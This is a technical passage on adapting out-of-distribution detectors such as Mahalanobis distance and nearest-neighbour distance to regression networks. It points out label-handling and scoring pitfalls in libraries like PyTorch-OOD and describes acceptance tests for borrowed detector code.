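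The classifier methods were usable only because this network has 101 outputs, so Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to tasks whose output resembles a classifier's. The experiment doesn't cover networks with a single output, where these scores don't work. It also doesn't test feature-based detectors or subtler shifts such as children's faces.

### Code that mistakes outcomes for labels

PyTorch-OOD's *General Information* specifies labels of zero or more for ID inputs and negative labels for OOD inputs. A usage example for version 0.1.8, in *A Library for Out-of-Distribution Detection with PyTorch*, passes each batch's scores and labels straight to the metrics function. In a regression dataset, the label column usually holds the outcome. If the outcome were temperature in Celsius, this code would count every day below freezing as OOD. If the user had standardised the outcomes, it would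 count about half the ID rows as OOD. Passing a label of 0 for every ID row and −1 for every OOD row avoids the problem.

The same convention affects fitting, because PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* requires the labels to be 0, 1, 2 and so on without gaps. An outcome such as 34.2 stops the program. Whole-year ages from 18 to 64 also stop it, because 0 to 17 are missing. But if the data include every age from 0 to 100, the code fits 101 class means, one for each age.

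The mixture-density code in PyTorch-OOD drops rows with negative labels and truncates the rest to whole numbers, so 34.9 becomes class 34. With standardised outcomes, it would silently discard about half the training data and put roughly two thirds of the remainder into one class. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* imports the same label filter, so dummy labels of zero are the safe choice there too.

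A user could replace the classes with clusters of features, but the mixture code would still not compute a mixture density. Its documentation gives the negative log-likelihood as the score, while the code returns the squared distance to the nearest cluster, divided by the number of features. According to a comment in the code, this preserves the ranking, which is true for a single cluster but not in general. Suppose one cluster has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an equally common one has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. An input at 2 is two standard deviations from its cluster's mean and an input at 115 is 1.5 from its own, so the code ranks the input at 2 as more anomalous. The likelihood gives the opposite order, because the second cluster is ten times as wide and the density at 115 is therefore lower.

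PyTorch-OOD's activation coverage detector gives every input the same score when a regression network has only one output, and it raises no warning. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nac* takes a softmax of the network's output and measures how the resulting loss changes with each neuron. The softmax of a single output is constant, so every gradient is zero, every neuron's activation state is exactly 0.5, and all inputs fall into the same histogram bins.

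Franke and colleagues avoid this by using the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the average prediction as the loss. For a single output this is $|f(x)-\bar y|/s$, where $\bar y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions on familiar data. Anyone who makes this change in PyTorch-OOD should also retune the steepness of the sigmoid (100 by default), because the new loss has gradients of a different size.

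### Mahalanobis distance with one Gaussian

The simplest way to adapt Mahalanobis distance is to treat all the training data as one class:

1. Switch the trained network to evaluation mode, so that dropout is off, and save the feature vector of every training input.
2. Compute the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of all these vectors together.
3. Score a new input by $(g(x)-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(g(x)-m)$.
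4. Set the threshold on held-out ID inputs.

In PyTorch-OOD, giving every row the label 0 produces this detector. The user should also set `eps` to zero or pass in features directly, because by default the code first shifts each input value by 0.002 in the direction that reduces the distance. This shift hardly matters for pixels between 0 and 1, but it would badly distort a table column whose values all lie between 0 and 0.01.

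Some libraries make it easier to fit a single Gaussian. The `fit` function in Caliber fits one mean and covariance if the user supplies no targets. Otherwise, it fits a separate Gaussian for each distinct target value, which could mean one per row for a continuous outcome.

The fourth step matters because a covariance matrix estimated from few rows fits those rows too closely. For normally distributed features with $D$ dimensions and $n$ training rows, the average score is about $D$ on the training rows but

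$$D\,\frac{n^2-1}{n(n-D-2)}$$

on new rows from the same distribution. With 512 features and 1,000 rows, that is about 512 against 1,054. A threshold set on the training rows would flag almost every familiar input.

Scaling each feature vector to unit length changes the Mahalanobis distance, even though the covariance matrix already adjusts for the scale of each feature. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) recommends this scaling for classifiers, where it consistently improved detection, after finding that the lengths of feature vectors vary much more than a Gaussian model with a shared covariance matrix would predict. In regression, the scaling could remove information the detector needs. If a network that counts cells represents a larger count by a longer vector in the same direction, the vectors for images with 100 and 190 cells become identical after scaling. A benchmark should therefore test the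 detector with and without scaling, at least on outcome-range splits.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Neighbour distance doesn't need classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stresses that it also requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and reports that it reduced the false positive rate on ImageNet classifiers by about 25% compared with a strong method based on Mahalanobis distance. But neighbour distance has no covariance matrix to correct for the scale of the features. Suppose an input is 100 units from its nearest training vector, mostly because of features with large values. If another feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes by 1, which is ten standard deviations, the distance rises to only 100.005.

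Dividing each feature by its standard deviation on the training data fixes this, but it also magnifies features that are almost constant. One can drop those features or set a minimum standard deviation. Cosine distance is another correction, but it has the same weakness on cell counts as unit-length scaling. Neighbour distance with cosine did about as well as mixture density on the synthetic datasets of Gustafsson and colleagues, so their networks probably didn't represent the count only by the feature vector's length.

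Existing implementations differ in which distance they use and how they combine the neighbours. DataEval's *OOD KNN* follows Kuan and Mueller and averages the cosine distances to $k$ neighbours, with Euclidean distance as an option. The Euclidean version in Detectors lets the user choose whether to average over the neighbours. The usual alternative to averaging is to use only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which can rank inputs differently. With $k=4$, suppose one input has neighbours at distances 1, 1, 1 and 9, and another has all four at distance 4. The second input is more unusual by the average distance (4 against 3), but the first is more unusual by the distance to the fourth neighbour (9 against 4).

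If the code computes a threshold from the stored training features, it must not count an input as its own neighbour. Otherwise one of the distances is zero, and with ten neighbours the average distance is at least 10% too low.

Both adaptations also require choosing a layer. The last layer before the head is the usual starting point, but it may have lost details that don't help the prediction, and earlier layers tend to keep more of them. Convolutional layers produce a grid of values for each channel, which PyTorch-OOD's Mahalanobis code reduces to one average per channel. A benchmark that combines layers should first standardise each layer's score on held-out ID inputs. Otherwise a layer with 512 features, whose squared Mahalanobis distance varies by about 32 across ID inputs, will dominate a layer with 64, whose distance varies by about 11. A benchmark can report the last layer as the main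 result and one earlier layer beside it, choosing both in advance.

### Binning the outcome

Dividing the outcome into bins and training the network to predict the bin makes every classifier score available, but it also changes what the scores measure. Suppose the bins are ten years wide and the ages of people with a given face have a standard deviation of four years. If the mean age is 35, in the middle of a bin, a perfectly trained network gives that bin a probability of 0.79. If the mean is 40, on the border between two bins, the largest probability is 0.49. A detector would rank the second face as much less familiar only because of where the designer put the border.

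Narrow bins reduce the border effect but turn the largest probability into a measure of noise. For bins of width $h$ and a normal outcome with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is approximately

$$\frac{h}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

so ranking by it is nearly the same as ranking by predicted variance.

Classifier scores also ignore the order of the bins. If a network with one-year bins puts half its probability on age 5 and half on age 60, the largest probability is 0.5, far higher than for an ordinary face. The standard deviation of the predicted age is 27.5 years, which would reveal the uncertainty. So for a network that outputs probabilities over ordered bins, the variance of the predicted distribution is a better first score than the largest probability.

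Binning changes the predictor too, because a weighted average of bin centres can't lie outside the range of the bins. A network with bins only for ages 18 to 64 can't predict 6 for a six-year-old, though an ordinary regression network could. The benchmark would then test detectors on a different model from the one people will use.

Bins do less harm, and can even help, when used only as labels for a feature detector on the original network. Suppose the features of the training faces follow a half circle of radius 1 as age increases. There are no training features at their overall mean, which lies 0.64 from the circle's centre, but a single Gaussian gives that point a distance of zero. With ten equal bins, a mean for each bin and a shared covariance matrix, the same point is 5.9 standard deviations from the nearest mean, while no training vector is more than 2.5 away. With five bins, these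 distances are 2.7 and 2.4, so the result depends heavily on the number of bins. Neighbour distance works on this curve without bins.

### Acceptance tests for borrowed code

A user can check a detector in an afternoon, before benchmarking it. The check starts with the metrics code, which can also be faulty. A changelog copied in Safety CLI's *pytorch ood* records a fix for an approximation error in one of the library's metrics. The eight inputs from the section on measurement make a good test of this code, since Detector B's scores, 1 to 8, should give an AUROC of 0.8125.

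Multiplying all eight scores by 100 should not change the AUROC. But according to a comment in PyTorch-OOD's mixture code, the AUROC function in torchmetrics, a common metrics package, applies a sigmoid to the scores. In single precision, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so scores of 100 to 800 would all tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. Mahalanobis distances on 512 features are typically in that range. Replacing each score with its rank divided by the number of inputs prevents these ties.

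Users can check code by reproducing a published result. OpenOOD provides classifiers from three training runs on each of its smaller datasets, along with leaderboard results to compare against. Matching one of these results confirms that the installation works, but it doesn't test any changes made for regression. To test those changes, the user could train a Gaussian network on Cells-Tails, reject images by mixture density, and compare the interval coverage and prediction rate with the values Gustafsson and colleagues report. If the published results are averages over five networks with a standard deviation of $s$, the result from a single new network should usually fall within about $2.2s$ of the average.

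According to the page for PyTorch-OOD 0.1.8, the library may multiply a paper's formula by −1 so that outliers get higher scores. The documentation prints the formula for Mahalanobis distance with the wrong sign, although the code is correct, so a detector copied from the formula would give outliers lower scores. It is safer to score the mean of the training features and a point ten standard deviations away, and confirm that the second score is higher.

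**Labelling a random half of the held-out ID inputs as OOD** should give an AUROC near 0.5. With $n$ inputs in each half, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$, so 95% of splits with $n = 500$ should give an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54. Inputs from the same patient or machine should again stay in the same half. Neither half should come from the training set. In the example with 512 features and 1,000 rows, Mahalanobis distance would separate training from held-out inputs almost perfectly, although they come from the same distribution.

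The next test is a **gross shift**, because the broken version of activation coverage passes the previous test with a constant score, which always gives an AUROC of 0.5. Moving every saved feature by ten standard deviations should raise the AUROC of a distance-based detector to nearly 1. The user should then repeat the test with grossly shifted inputs, such as landscapes for an age predictor. If the detector passes on features but fails on inputs, its code is probably fine, and the network is giving landscapes the same features as faces. Taking features from an earlier layer might fix that, but adjusting the detector's formula won't.

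Users can check an implementation by comparing it with another. Two programs that compute the same formula should rank the inputs identically, even if their scores are on different scales. For Mahalanobis distance, users can compare Caliber without targets to PyTorch-OOD with all labels set to 0. For neighbour distance, they can scale all feature vectors to unit length and set $k=1$. The squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance, so a Euclidean and a cosine implementation must produce the same ranking.

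Differences between libraries often come from small stabilising constants, which matter most for features that never vary in training, like the constant feature in phepy's third toy problem. Alibi Detect would ignore such a feature because it discards directions in which the training data vary by less than a set minimum, according to its *alibi_detect.od.pytorch.mahalanobis module*. PyTorch-OOD keeps the feature and adds one millionth to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it, so the feature would dominate the score. A benchmark should therefore report the library, its version and this constant next to the result.
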